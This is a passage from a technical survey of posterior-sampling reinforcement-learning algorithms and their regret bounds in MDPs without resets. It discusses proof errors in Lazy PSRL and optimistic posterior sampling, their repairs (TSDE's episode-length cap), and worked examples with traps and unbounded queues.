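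Now take the resets away and let PSRL draw a new model every H steps, wherever it happens to be. Most of the proof still works. The state in which a block of H steps begins is part of the history, so the best achievable value from that state cancels as before. The one-step errors and the visit counts don't involve the reset at all. What comes out is a bound of the same order, HS√(AT log(SAT)), on the sum over all blocks of

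(best expected H-step reward from the present state) − (expected H-step reward of μ_k from the present state).

This bound holds for regret against policies that work over a horizon of H, but the benchmark now starts each block in whatever state the agent has reached. In the heaven-and-hell environment, the expected loss is H/2 in the first block and zero in every later one, so the total easily satisfies the bound. Yet the agent loses, on average, half of the discounted reward available from the first step. With resets, the agent and the optimal policy start every episode from the same distribution, so the bound would not leave out such a loss.

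The same sum can miss losses even when every mistake is reversible. For example, an agent may be in a state where it receives a reward of 0.2 per step, but can try to move to a state where it would receive 1 per step forever. An attempt gives no reward and succeeds with probability 1/100. With 20 steps left, one attempt gives up 0.2 and adds at most 0.01 × 0.8 × 19 ≈ 0.15 in expected later reward, so the best 20-step policy is to stay. Discounting with γ = 0.95 leads to the same decision, as the correspondence implies. An agent that follows this policy has no regret by the 20-step measure, but its average reward per step is 0.8 below the best possible.

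A fixed H proportional to 1/(1−γ) determines how far ahead the agent should plan, but it gives no useful bound on the discounted reward lost since the first step when mistakes are permanent, or on average-reward regret when H is too short. In simulations without resets, Osband and colleagues dropped the fixed H and let PSRL draw a new model whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair had doubled, a rule taken from UCRL2. This version lost 106 points in RiverSwim, where the agent can always swim back, but the paper proves no regret bound for it.

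## Removing the resets: a failed proof and its repair

Posterior sampling did well on RiverSwim even without resets, but no one proved a regret bound for it in weakly communicating MDPs until four years later. A proof published in between turned out to be wrong. Without resets, the quantity to bound is the average-reward regret Tλ(M*) − (r_1 + … + r_T), averaged over the prior.

### When to change the policy

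An agent that never resets has to decide how long to keep each sampled model. Strens suggested matching this to how far ahead the agent plans, but an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward has no finite planning horizon. Osband and Van Roy give three reasons against any fixed length H. If H is too short, the agent may never learn the best policy, like the agent in the previous section that settled for 0.2 per step. If H is too long, the agent keeps following a poor policy well after it has enough data to reject it. With any H, a change of policy can leave the agent in a state that suited the old policy but not the new one. If the span is at most B, the agent can lose up to B points at each change, and so up to BT/H points over T/H changes, which is linear in T.

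Suppose two rooms give noisy rewards with the same mean of 1/2, and walking from one to the other takes a step that earns no reward. In each sampled model, one of the rooms looks slightly better. An agent that samples a new model every 20 steps and changes rooms half of those times loses half a point every 40 steps, or 1,250 points in 100,000 steps, and the loss continues at the same rate.

UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Auer and colleagues, lets the data set the length. Write N_k(s, a) for the number of times the agent took action a in state s before episode k. The episode ends when the agent reaches a state s whose prescribed action a it has already taken N_k(s, a) times during the episode, or once if N_k(s, a) is zero. No count can more than double within an episode, so the estimates behind the current policy are never badly out of date. As the counts grow, the episodes get longer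 and the changes rarer. The number of episodes in T steps is at most

SA log2( 8T / (SA) ),

which for S = 6, A = 2 and T = 100,000 is 192. The total cost of changing policies is therefore at most 192B, and it grows only logarithmically with T.

Optimistic algorithms can use such variable episodes without trouble. In each episode, UCRL2 picks the most favorable model in its confidence set. As long as the set contains the true MDP, the model's average reward λ_k is at least λ(M*), up to a small computing error. The product of λ(M*) − λ_k and the episode's length is then at most zero, up to that error, whatever the length is and whatever determined it. Auer and colleagues bound UCRL2's regret by 34DS√(AT log(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where D is the diameter.

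Bartlett and Tewari use the same doubling rule in their algorithm REGAL but replace the diameter with the span. REGAL picks the model that maximizes λ minus a penalty proportional to the span, which stops it from pursuing rewards that would take very long to reach. The right size for the penalty depends on how often the agent will visit each state-action pair in the coming episode, so nobody can run the algorithm as stated. A variant called REGAL.D uses a guess of the episode's length instead, but Fruit and colleagues found a mistake in the proof of its regret bound. The remaining variant, REGAL.C, takes an upper bound B on the span as input and considers only models whose span is at most B. Its regret is of order BS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, which was the rate posterior sampling had to match.

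Doubling can cause long stretches of bad play late in a run, which these bounds don't show. If the algorithm drops an optimal policy to test another one, the test lasts until some count has doubled, which can take a long time once the counts are large. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, prove that the expected loss after such a late switch grows linearly with the time that follows, for UCRL2, REGAL and most of their successors. In their simulations, the stretches of bad play get longer over time even though the total regret stays within its bound. They propose a different stopping rule, under which this loss grows only logarithmically. The result covers ergodic MDPs, and communicating ones in which the learner knows which transitions are possible.

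### Lazy PSRL and the error in its proof

*Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari, 2014) combines posterior sampling with a rule of this kind in an algorithm called Lazy PSRL. Its motivating example is a controller for mass-produced machines that differ slightly from one another. The prior describes the variation on the production line, and Bayesian regret is the average loss over all the machines sold. The paper's theorem allows infinitely many states if small changes in the unknown parameters have small effects on the next state.

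Lazy PSRL keeps a matrix V that summarizes how much data it has, and draws a new model when the determinant of V has more than doubled since the last draw. In a finite MDP, V is diagonal, and the entry for each state-action pair is its number of visits plus its prior counts. The determinant is the product of these entries, so it doubles when one entry doubles, but also when 12 entries each grow by 6%. Lazy PSRL therefore tends to redraw earlier than it would under UCRL2's rule. The claimed regret is Õ(√T), plus the total error from solving the sampled models imprecisely.

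The proof begins by replacing the true average reward λ(M*) with the sampled one, λ(M_k), at every step. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari justify this by the fact that the two have the same distribution given the history at the start of the episode. For a single step chosen in advance of the episode, the fact is enough:

E[ λ(M*) − λ(M_k) | history ] = 0.

But the regret adds up all the steps, so each episode contributes this difference multiplied by its length L_k. The expectation

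E[ L_k ( λ(M*) − λ(M_k) ) | history ]

can differ from zero, because L_k depends on where the agent goes during the episode. That depends both on the true environment and on the policy the agent took from the sampled one. If long episodes tend to occur when the sampled model is too pessimistic, the product is positive on average even though the difference alone is not. Osband and Van Roy discovered the error. An agent that redraws at fixed times, or at random times unrelated to its observations, does not have this problem.

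They illustrate it with an environment that has one state and one action, whose reward is always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The agent draws a model and keeps it until it receives its first reward of 1 or until step 1,000. Over the first 1,000 steps there are four equally likely cases.

| True reward | Sampled reward | Length of first episode | Length × (true − sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|
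| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

If the true reward is 1, the agent knows this after one step, and all later draws are correct. The expected sum is therefore

¼ × 1 − ¼ × 1,000 = −249.75,

whereas the faulty step requires it to be 0. Osband and Van Roy print the value with the opposite sign, as ¼ × 1,000 − ¼ × 1, which doesn't follow from their definitions. The equality fails with either sign, but the sign decides how much harm the failure does. The agent has no choices here, so its true regret is zero. Substituting the sampled reward for the true one turns this zero into +249.75. An upper bound that overstates the regret by 250 points is wasteful but still valid.

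The printed value results from reversing the stopping rule, so that the agent keeps its model until the first reward of 0 or until step 1,000. The long episodes then occur when the true reward is 1, the expected sum is +249.75, and the substitution gives a "regret" of −249.75 for an agent whose regret is zero. Because the substitution can understate the regret by this much, the argument cannot establish an upper bound.

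Both stopping rules are artificial, and with a single state the doubling rule would be harmless, because the counts grow at the same speed whatever the reward is. With more states it can fail too. Take ten states with one action each and two equally likely environments. In one, the action moves the agent around a ring of all ten states and pays 1 per step. In the other, it leads to the first state from everywhere, the first state included, and pays nothing. The agent starts in the first state with all counts at zero. Under UCRL2's rule, the first episode ends when the agent is back in a state it has already visited, which takes ten steps in the ring and one step otherwise. After that it knows which environment it is in. The expected sum is

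¼ × 10 − ¼ × 1 = 2.25,

and it has the harmful sign. The amount is small because the counts started at zero. Late in a run an episode can last for thousands of steps, and nothing in the argument limits how strongly its length depends on the true environment.

None of this refutes the theorem, and Osband and Van Roy suggest treating it as a conjecture. The algorithm worked tolerably well when Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari tested it on a model of a web server, where the controller sets how many connections to serve and how long to keep idle ones open. Over 1,000 steps, its regret was slightly higher than that of an optimistic algorithm when the noise was low, and lower when the noise was ten times as large. It also avoided the hard optimization problem that the optimistic algorithm has to solve.

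### A cap on the next episode

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument by changing the algorithm. Their method, Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes (TSDE), is PSRL with a new rule for when to redraw. An episode ends as soon as one of two things happens:

1. The episode has lasted one step longer than the previous one.
2. The number of visits to some state-action pair has more than doubled since the episode began.

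In an environment with one state and one action, the episodes last 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps. The cap would allow the first episode two steps, because the algorithm sets the length before it to 1, but the doubling rule ends it after one, when the first visit raises the count from 0 to 1. From then on, the cap takes effect no later than the doubling rule. With more states, the doubling rule can cut an episode short, and the next cap is then one step more than the shortened length. If an episode that could have run for 90 steps stops after 4, the next can last at most 5.

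The theorem requires every MDP that the prior allows to be weakly communicating with a span of at most B. The regret over T steps is then at most

(B + 1) √( 2SAT log T ) + 49 BS √( AT log(AT) ),

which is of order BS√(AT) up to logarithms, the same as for REGAL.C. TSDE doesn't take B as an input, nor does it need to know T in advance. The agent knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions. According to Ouyang and colleagues, learning the rewards as well would add a constant factor.

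To prove the bound, they start from the equation that defines the bias. Write h_k for the bias in the sampled MDP M_k. At every step of episode k the agent takes the action that is optimal in M_k, so

r(s_t, a_t) = λ(M_k) + h_k(s_t) − Σ P_k(s′ | s_t, a_t) h_k(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Subtracting this from λ(M*) and adding up all the steps splits the regret into three parts:

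R0 = E[ sum of λ(M*) − λ(M_k) ]

R1 = E[ sum of h_k(s_{t+1}) − h_k(s_t) ]

R2 = E[ sum of Σ P_k(s′ | s_t, a_t) h_k(s′) − h_k(s_{t+1}) ].

The faulty proof set R0 to zero. R1 is the regret from changing policies. Within each episode, its terms cancel except for the last bias minus the first. This difference is at most B, so R1 is at most B times the expected number of episodes, E[K].

R2 measures the errors in the sampled transition probabilities, and Ouyang and colleagues handle it much as the 2013 proof did. On average, h_k(s_{t+1}) equals Σ P*(s′ | s_t, a_t) h_k(s′), which leaves the differences P_k − P* multiplied by h_k. The function h_k varies by at most B, whereas the episodic value function varied by up to H. The doubling rule ensures that the count at the start of the episode is at least half the current count, which introduces a factor of √2. The resulting bound is 49BS√(AT log(AT)).

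### Why the cap repairs the argument

The posterior sampling lemma applies to any quantity that the history at the start of the episode determines. The length of the coming episode isn't such a quantity, but its cap is, since the agent knows how long the last episode was. To use this, define c(M) = 1 − λ(M), the reward per step that even the best policy in M fails to collect. With L_k for the length of episode k,

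R0 = E[ L_1 c(M_1) + … + L_K c(M_K) ] − T E[ c(M*) ].

Since c is never negative and L_k ≤ L_{k−1} + 1, each term satisfies

E[ L_k c(M_k) ] ≤ E[ (L_{k−1} + 1) c(M_k) ] = E[ (L_{k−1} + 1) c(M*) ].

The equality follows from the posterior sampling lemma, which now applies. The start time of episode k is random, but the history up to that time determines it, so the lemma still holds. Working with c instead of λ matters because R0 contains −L_k λ(M_k). Replacing L_k with something larger would make this term smaller, so it would not give an upper bound.

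It remains to add up the caps. They exceed the true lengths by

(L_0 + 1 − L_1) + (L_1 + 1 − L_2) + … + (L_{K−1} + 1 − L_K) = K + L_0 − L_K,

where L_0 = 1 by convention. This is at most K, because the last episode has at least one step. The lengths themselves add up to T, so the caps add up to at most T + K, and R0 ≤ E[ K c(M*) ] ≤ E[K]. The proof therefore pays for the dependence between length and environment with at most one point per episode.

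In the one-state example, adding the cap to the original stopping rule limits the first episode to at most two steps and changes the expected sum from −249.75 to ¼ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = −0.25.

A cap helps only if it leaves the number of episodes sublinear in T. Ouyang and colleagues count them by dividing the run into stretches, with a new stretch beginning whenever the doubling rule ends an episode. Within a stretch, each episode except the last runs to its cap and so is one step longer than the one before. A stretch of n episodes therefore lasts at least

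1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

steps, and n is at most √(2 × its length). A count can double only about log2 T times, so there are at most SA log2 T stretches. Their lengths add up to T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots is largest when all stretches are equally long, which gives

K ≤ √( 2SAT log2 T ).

For S = 6, A = 2 and T = 100,000, this is about 6,300, compared with 192 under the doubling rule alone. The cap makes the agent change its policy far more often, but K still grows only like √T up to a logarithmic factor, so the combined bound (B + 1)E[K] on R0 and R1 grows no faster in T than the bound on R2.

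More episodes also mean more planning, because the agent has to solve a new MDP in each one, though it need not solve it exactly. Episode k has at most k + 1 steps, so if its policy falls short of the optimality equation for M_k by at most 1/(k + 1) per step, the approximation adds at most 1 to the regret of each episode and at most √(2SAT log T) in total.

When TSDE appeared, its rate equaled the best known bound for weakly communicating MDPs, although existing lower bounds left room for improvement in B and S. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) studies worst-case bounds whose leading term is √(BSAT), where B is the true span. This is smaller than TSDE's rate by a factor of √(BS), which is 7.7 for a span of 10 and six states. The same paper proves that an algorithm that isn't given the span in advance cannot keep its regret within √(BSAT) + B^α SA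 in every MDP, up to logarithms, if α is less than 2. TSDE also runs without B, but its theorem assumes a prior that limits the span.

### Simulations without resets

Ouyang and colleagues compared TSDE with UCRL2, Lazy PSRL and TSMDP, a posterior sampling method that redraws whenever the agent returns to one chosen state. They used RiverSwim and random MDPs with six states and two actions, and averaged 500 runs of 100,000 steps. All the posterior sampling methods used independent Dirichlet priors with counts of 0.1.

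On the random MDPs, TSDE had the lowest regret, far below that of UCRL2 and TSMDP. On RiverSwim, it clearly beat UCRL2 and Lazy PSRL. TSMDP did slightly better than TSDE when it redrew at the left end of the river and much worse when it redrew at the third state, but an agent that doesn't know its environment can't tell which state to choose.

The comparison with Lazy PSRL is the most informative, because both algorithms redraw when their visit counts have grown enough, but only TSDE caps episode length. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the cap improves learning as well as making the proof work. This is plausible because a short episode limits the loss from an unlucky draw, as Boone and Gaujal's analysis of overlong episodes suggests. However, the algorithms also differ in how they measure growth in visit counts, since Lazy PSRL uses a determinant rule and TSDE a doubling rule. Running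 TSDE with and without the cap would isolate the cap's effect.

As in the episodic case, the bound is too large to constrain these numbers. With S = 6, A = 2 and T = 100,000, its second term alone is about 459,000B, which exceeds the trivial bound T once B is above 0.22. In this version of RiverSwim, B must be at least 1, because the trip from the left end to the right takes at least five steps and the agent loses at least 0.2 on each compared with the best average. RiverSwim is again a fixed environment, and TSDE's success there led Ouyang and colleagues to conjecture a bound of the same order for every individual environment.

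### What the prior has to exclude

The assumption that rules out traps enters at the first step of the proof. The equation for r(s_t, a_t) uses a single number λ(M_k) for all states, so the best average reward must not depend on where the agent is. In heaven and hell it does. An optimal agent starting from s_0 averages 1, and if we put λ = 1 into the equation for hell, we get

h(hell) + 1 = 0 + h(hell),

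which no value of h(hell) satisfies. Without a bias function, R1 and R2 have no meaning. TSDE can still run in this environment, but like every algorithm it has a Bayesian regret of T/2.

The theorem applies again once the trap is removed. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not which action leads to heaven, and has the slow way out of hell from the first section. Then λ = 1 in every state, and the span is 101, the average number of steps from hell to heaven. With B = 101, three states and two actions, the theorem's bound falls below T only after about 11 billion steps, whereas TSDE loses about 50 points in expectation.

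The proof bounds h_k, the bias in the sampled model, and never uses the bias in the true one. But the agent samples from the posterior, so at the start of each episode the sampled and true MDPs have the same distribution. B therefore has to bound the span of every model the agent might draw, however unlikely, as well as that of the true environment. Suppose the prior gives a total probability of 1/1000 to the two versions of heaven and hell, and the rest to harmless environments with a small span. In heaven and hell, every algorithm loses at least T/2 on average, so the Bayesian regret is at least T/2000, less a constant. This is linear in T, so any proof of sublinear regret needs an assumption about such cases.

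The Dirichlet priors in the simulations violate the assumption in a less obvious way. A draw from a Dirichlet distribution gives every next state a positive probability. In each sampled MDP, then, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the span is finite. What is missing is a common bound. Consider two states with one action each, where the first state pays 0 and the second pays 1. Let ε be the probability of moving from the first to the second and δ that of moving back. Then

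λ = ε / (ε + δ) and h(2) − h(1) = 1 / (ε + δ).

The span exceeds any given b if ε + δ < 1/b, which has positive probability under the prior for every b. With Dirichlet counts of 0.1, this probability is about 0.25 × b^(−0.2) for large b, so the span exceeds 1,000 in 6% of the draws and a million in 1.6%. Replacing B with the average span wouldn't help, because a tail this heavy makes the average infinite.

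The same happens with six states and two actions whenever the best reward in one state is higher than in another. Some draws from the prior make the better state easy to stay in and the worse one almost impossible to leave, since the probability of leaving can be arbitrarily close to zero. An agent with 100,000 steps can't distinguish a state it can never leave from one it leaves once in ten million tries, so such a draw is effectively a trap. The theorem of Ouyang and colleagues therefore doesn't cover their own experiments on random MDPs, even though those environments are drawn from the prior.

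Apart from the error about episode lengths, Lazy PSRL has the same problem, because its theorem also assumes one bound on the bias function for every model in the prior's support. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari state a corollary for finite MDPs with Dirichlet priors, but in proving it they check only the other conditions.

One can satisfy the assumption by choosing some B and truncating the prior to exclude all models with a span larger than B. In principle, the agent can then sample by drawing a model from the ordinary Dirichlet posterior, computing its span, and drawing again if the span exceeds B. In the two-state example with B = 1,000, it would at first reject about one draw in 16. However, truncation rules out slow escapes before the agent has seen any data. If the true environment has a span of 5,000, every model the agent draws will have too small a span, and the bound no longer applies.

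## Bounds for every environment of finite diameter

Each regret bound in the last two sections applies to posterior sampling's average regret over the prior. This average can be small even if the agent does very badly in some environments, as long as they have little prior probability. A worst-case bound also covers those environments, but its proof can't use the posterior sampling lemma, because a fixed environment doesn't have the same distribution as a draw from the posterior.

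### Dividing by the prior probability

The first section bounds the regret in a single environment by the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior probability p. If the Bayesian regret is at most c√T, the bound on the average becomes useful, meaning it falls below T, after c² steps. The bound for the single environment is c√T/p, which falls below T only after c²/p² steps. With p = 1/1000, that is a million times later.

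For continuous priors, Osband and colleagues divide by the probability of a whole family of environments, so their argument covers the family as a whole and not each member. Their conclusion that regret grows hardly faster than √T as long as the true MDP is not impossible under the prior is therefore too strong. A family small enough to describe one environment well also has a tiny probability. For example, with six states, two actions and a uniform prior over transition probabilities, the environments whose transition probabilities all lie within 0.05 of the true ones have a total prior probability below 10⁻³⁵.

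The factor 1/p can reflect regret that PSRL actually incurs. Suppose that in each episode of 20 steps an agent chooses between a familiar job, with a reward of 1/2 per step, and an unfamiliar one, whose reward per step is 1 with prior probability 1/1000 and 0 otherwise. PSRL tries the unfamiliar job only when it samples the favorable model, which happens on average once in 1,000 episodes. If the job is bad, the agent loses 10 points in the episode when it finds out. If the job is good, the agent first spends 999 episodes on average in the familiar one and loses 9,990 points. In a long run the Bayesian regret is therefore about 20. Dividing by p = 1/1000 gives a bound of about 20,000 for the environment where the unfamiliar job is good, which is only about twice the actual regret there.

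### Redrawing at a fixed state

Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, treat the environment as fixed and the prior as a setting of the algorithm. Their method is the previous section's TSMDP, with the starting state s_0 as the place where it redraws. Their main assumption concerns the returns to s_0. For every model that the prior allows, the policy that is optimal in that model must keep bringing the agent back to s_0 in the true environment. The prior must also put enough weight on and around the true environment, and no model may rule out a transition that can really happen. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all T above some T_0,

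number of steps with a suboptimal action ≤ b + c log T.

The logarithm comes from the speed at which evidence builds up. Suppose that an action opens a door with probability 0.8 in the true environment and 0.4 in a rival model. Each try lowers the logarithm of the rival's weight, relative to the true model's, by an average of

0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33.

This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. After about 34 tries, the rival model's relative weight falls to 1/100,000, so an agent with 100,000 steps will hardly ever draw it again. The rivals that cause the most regret are those that match the true model wherever the agent follows the optimal policy, because the agent can rule them out only while acting suboptimally.

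Gopalan and Mannor's bound on average-reward regret is of order √T, up to a very slowly growing factor. It can't be logarithmic, because even the optimal policy's total reward differs from Tλ by about √T through chance alone.

The constants b, c and T_0 depend on the environment and can be enormous. Suppose the only action in s_0 gives reward 1 and leads to a room that gives no reward. The room has two doors back to s_0. One fails once in a million tries, and the other is jammed and opens only once in a million tries. The agent starts with equal odds on which is which. The diameter is about 1 and all the assumptions hold. But TSMDP redraws only in s_0, so an agent that has drawn the wrong model pushes the jammed door for a million steps on average, even though the other door has been the better choice under its posterior since the first failure. It loses half a point per step, and it draws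 the wrong model half the time, so the expected loss before the first return is about 250,000. Under UCRL2's doubling rule, the agent would redraw after one failed push. If the jammed door never opened, the assumption about returns would fail, and an agent that drew the wrong model would never leave the room.

In Gopalan and Mannor's simulation, TSMDP controls a queue of up to 50 packets without knowing two parameters of the arrival rate. It had much lower regret than UCRL2 over long runs. They attribute this to the shared parameters, which let TSMDP learn about all 51 states from each arrival. According to the values they report, the prior's grid of 190 parameter pairs doesn't include the true pair, so their theorem doesn't strictly apply to this test.

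### Several samples for each action

A bound with such constants gives no common limit for a whole class of environments. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, set out to find one for all communicating MDPs. The agent knows the rewards but neither the transition probabilities nor the diameter D. With the settings of the journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022), the algorithm runs as follows:

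1. Divide the run into epochs by UCRL2's doubling rule.
2. For each pair with at least η visits, draw ψ transition vectors from a widened posterior. This is a Dirichlet distribution with the count (N(s′) + ω)/κ for each next state s′, where N(s′) is the number of observed moves to s′, and ω and κ are of order log T.
3. For each pair with fewer visits, lower all observed frequencies by a margin of error and give the freed probability to one next state picked at random. Do this ψ times.
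4. Combine all the samples into one extended MDP. It has the same states, but each action now comes in ψ versions, one per sampled vector.
5. Find the policy with the highest average reward in the extended MDP and follow it until the epoch ends, ignoring which version of an action it prescribes.

The combined MDP makes the algorithm optimistic because the planner picks the most favorable sample along with each action. One sample per state-action pair would rarely be enough. For the sampled MDP to look at least as good as the true one, the draws should be favorable in every state where the optimal policy acts. If there are six such states, each with an independent chance of 1/2, this happens with probability 1/64. With ψ samples per pair, only one sample for each pair has to be favorable. If each sample is favorable with probability 1/6 and ψ = 100, the probability that none of a pair's samples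 is favorable is (5/6)^100, or about one in 80 million.

The proof therefore needs a lower bound on the probability that a sample is favorable. An anti-concentration inequality provides this by bounding from below the probability that a random quantity deviates from its mean by a given amount. Agrawal and Jia prove one for the Dirichlet distribution by breaking the random vector into independent beta variables. Their inequality holds for any fixed values of the next states. With a probability of order 1/S, the average value under a draw exceeds its mean by at least σ/(8√m), less a small correction, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value and m is the sum of the Dirichlet counts.

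Dividing the counts by κ makes m smaller, which widens the draws. For S = 6, A = 2, T = 100,000 and the lowest confidence level the theorem permits, κ is about 2,140, so the standard deviation of a draw grows by a factor of about 46. If the observed average is three standard errors below the true value, then under a normal approximation this widening raises the probability that a posterior draw reaches or exceeds the true value from 0.1% to 47%.

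These settings are chosen to make the proof work and are impractical. For the same S, A and T, η is about 200 million visits, so an agent with 100,000 steps never uses step 2 and never samples from a posterior. Agrawal and Jia did not try to optimize the constants, and they suspect that a better analysis could do without step 3.

### Where the diameter enters

Let h* be the bias in the true MDP. The anti-concentration inequality applies to h* because it is fixed, though unknown. If every state-action pair has a sample that is favorable for h*, the extended MDP contains a policy that uses those samples and takes the actions that are optimal in the true MDP. The average reward of this policy falls short of λ by at most about D√(SA/T), so the total shortfall over the run is at most about D√(SAT). The factor D appears because the values of h* differ by at most D.

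The diameter enters again when the agent follows its policy in the true environment. Write P_k for the sampled transition probabilities that the policy relies on and h_k for the bias in the extended MDP. As in the proof for TSDE, most of the remaining regret comes from the sum over next states

Σ [ P_k(s′ | s, a) − P*(s′ | s, a) ] h_k(s′).

TSDE's theorem bounds h_k through an assumption about every model in the prior. Agrawal and Jia don't need this assumption because they prove that, for large enough T, the extended MDP has diameter at most 2D with high probability. It is therefore enough for the true environment to have finite diameter, even though a single Dirichlet draw can have a very large span.

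If the environment has a trap, D is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. In the heaven-and-hell environment with the slow way out, D is 101. Even if the theorem's unstated constant were 1, the bound there would fall below T only after about 200 billion steps. Using D instead of the span can also make the bound looser than necessary, as in the first section's three-state chain.

### The claimed improvement by √S

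The 2017 conference paper claimed a regret bound of Õ(D√(SAT)) for T ≥ S⁵A, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of √S. The journal version replaces this with a weaker bound of Õ(DS√(AT)), the same order as UCRL2's.

The difference comes from one inequality. Since h_k depends on the samples, the proof has to bound the sum above for the worst h_k with values between 0 and 2D. In *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017), a longer version of the conference paper, the main term of this bound is of order D/√N after N visits, as if h_k were fixed in advance. The bound relies on a lemma about the L1 distance between the observed and true transition probabilities. For any number of states, this distance is supposed to reach √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) with probability at most δ.

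*Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample in which all S next states are equally likely. For large N, the distance then averages √(2(S − 1)/(πN)) and is rarely far from that. With S = 100, the average is 7.9/√N, but the lemma implies that the distance reaches this value with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The paper covers only the limit of large N, which is enough because the lemma is stated for every N. The counterexample refutes the lemma but not the original regret bound, which the algorithm might still satisfy.

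The journal version applies the inequality for fixed values to a grid fine enough to approximate every possible h_k. The grid has on the order of N^S points, and covering all of them at once puts a factor of S under the square root. The main term of the deviation becomes D√(S/N), up to logarithms, and with probability at least 1 − ρ the regret is

O( DS √(AT) log²(SAT/ρ) )

for T of at least order S⁴A³. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, also report that Agrawal and Jia acknowledged the mistake.

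Auer and colleagues proved a lower bound: any algorithm has regret of at least order √(DSAT) on some MDP of diameter D. The journal version's bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of √(DS), or about 11 for D = 20 and S = 6. Agrawal and Jia credit Zhang and Ji with an algorithm that reaches √(DSAT) up to logarithms, but it is inefficient to run because it has to optimize over a nonconvex set.

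### Episodes and goals

Agrawal and Jia left open whether fewer samples would suffice and whether the dependence on S could be improved. Tiapkin and colleagues show that both are possible for episodic tasks. Their algorithm, OPSRL, takes about 12 log(2SAHK/δ) samples per state-action pair and step of the episode, or 214 for S = 6, A = 2, H = 20, K = 5,000 and δ = 0.05. They prove this is enough with a sharper anti-concentration inequality, which shows that each sample is favorable with a constant probability instead of one of order 1/S. OPSRL also needs no special rule for rarely visited pairs, because its prior sends every untried action to a fictitious state with a reward of 2 per step, more than any real state gives. With high probability, its regret in any episodic MDP is Õ(√(SAH³K)) for large K, which matches the lower bound for MDPs whose transition probabilities may change from step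 to step.

Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, extend the method to tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and B⋆ is an upper limit on the optimal policy's expected cost from any state. Over K episodes, the regret is

Õ( B⋆ √(SAK) + B⋆ S² A ),

and its leading term again matches the lower bound. An episode can last arbitrarily long, so a trap would be as harmful here as in a run without resets. The theorem excludes traps by assuming that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The algorithm also needs B⋆ as an input, because it assigns its fictitious state a cost of −2B⋆.

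PSQL, the algorithm in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025), does not model the transitions. It stores an estimate of each Q-value, which is the expected reward from taking an action now and acting optimally for the rest of the episode. After trying an action n times, PSQL draws its Q-value from a normal distribution around the estimate with variance 64H³/(n + 1). It takes the action with the highest draw, then moves the estimate towards a target, the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The step size is (H + 1)/(H + n), rather than the 1/n of a plain average. This gives recent targets more weight, because the early ones rely on poor estimates of later values.

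PSQL's worst-case regret is Õ(H²√(SAT)), a factor of H above the lower bound of H√(SAT). Agrawal and colleagues list an optimistic version of Q-learning that already reaches H√(SAT), so Q-learning itself doesn't explain the gap. They say the main difficulty is that errors build up, because each target contains estimates that are themselves uncertain. The proof compensates with so much noise that, for H = 20, the standard deviation of a draw exceeds the highest possible Q-value, 20, until the agent has tried the action about 1,280 times. In preliminary experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, a version with a simpler target had lower regret than several rival methods, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

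## Unbounded state spaces and the assumption of stability

TSDE's regret bound for weakly communicating MDPs is of order BS√(AT), up to logarithms, so it is vacuous when the number of states S is infinite. Queues and most physical systems have infinitely many states, and often no finite span B. In such systems, a policy that is optimal for the sampled model can make the true system's state grow without bound, which can't happen in a finite MDP with bounded rewards.

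### A queue with an untested machine

Suppose that at each step a job joins a queue with probability 0.5. If a job is already waiting, the agent assigns it to one of two machines. The old machine finishes the job in that step with probability 0.55. The new machine's probability is either 0.7 or 0.4, and the agent considers both equally likely. The cost of each step is the number of jobs in the queue. With costs in place of rewards, regret is the total cost minus T times the best average cost.

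If the new machine is the slow kind, the best policy always uses the old one. The queue then has 5 jobs on average and, whenever it isn't empty, shrinks by 0.05 jobs per step. Clearing x jobs takes 20x steps on average, so the diameter is infinite, even though the agent can get from any queue length to any other. The bias, here an extra cost, is h(x) = 10x², which satisfies the optimality equation for x ≥ 1:

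h(x) + 5 = x + 0.225 h(x + 1) + 0.275 h(x − 1) + 0.5 h(x).

A queue of 100 jobs therefore costs 100,000 points more than an empty one, and no finite B bounds the span.

An agent that samples the model with the fast machine always uses the new machine. Whether this works depends on the true environment.

| True success rate of the new machine | Machine in use | Average change per step in a non-empty queue |
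|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | new | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | old | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | old | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | new | +0.1 |

Each environment has a policy that keeps the queue short. The queue grows without limit only when the agent uses the policy for the fast machine on the slow one. After 1,000 steps of this, about 100 jobs are waiting and the agent has lost about 50,000 points. It loses another 100,000 clearing the backlog with the old machine. The loss grows with the square of the time spent on the wrong policy. In a finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent could lose at most 1,000 points plus the span from those 1,000 steps.

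### Stability for every pair of model and policy

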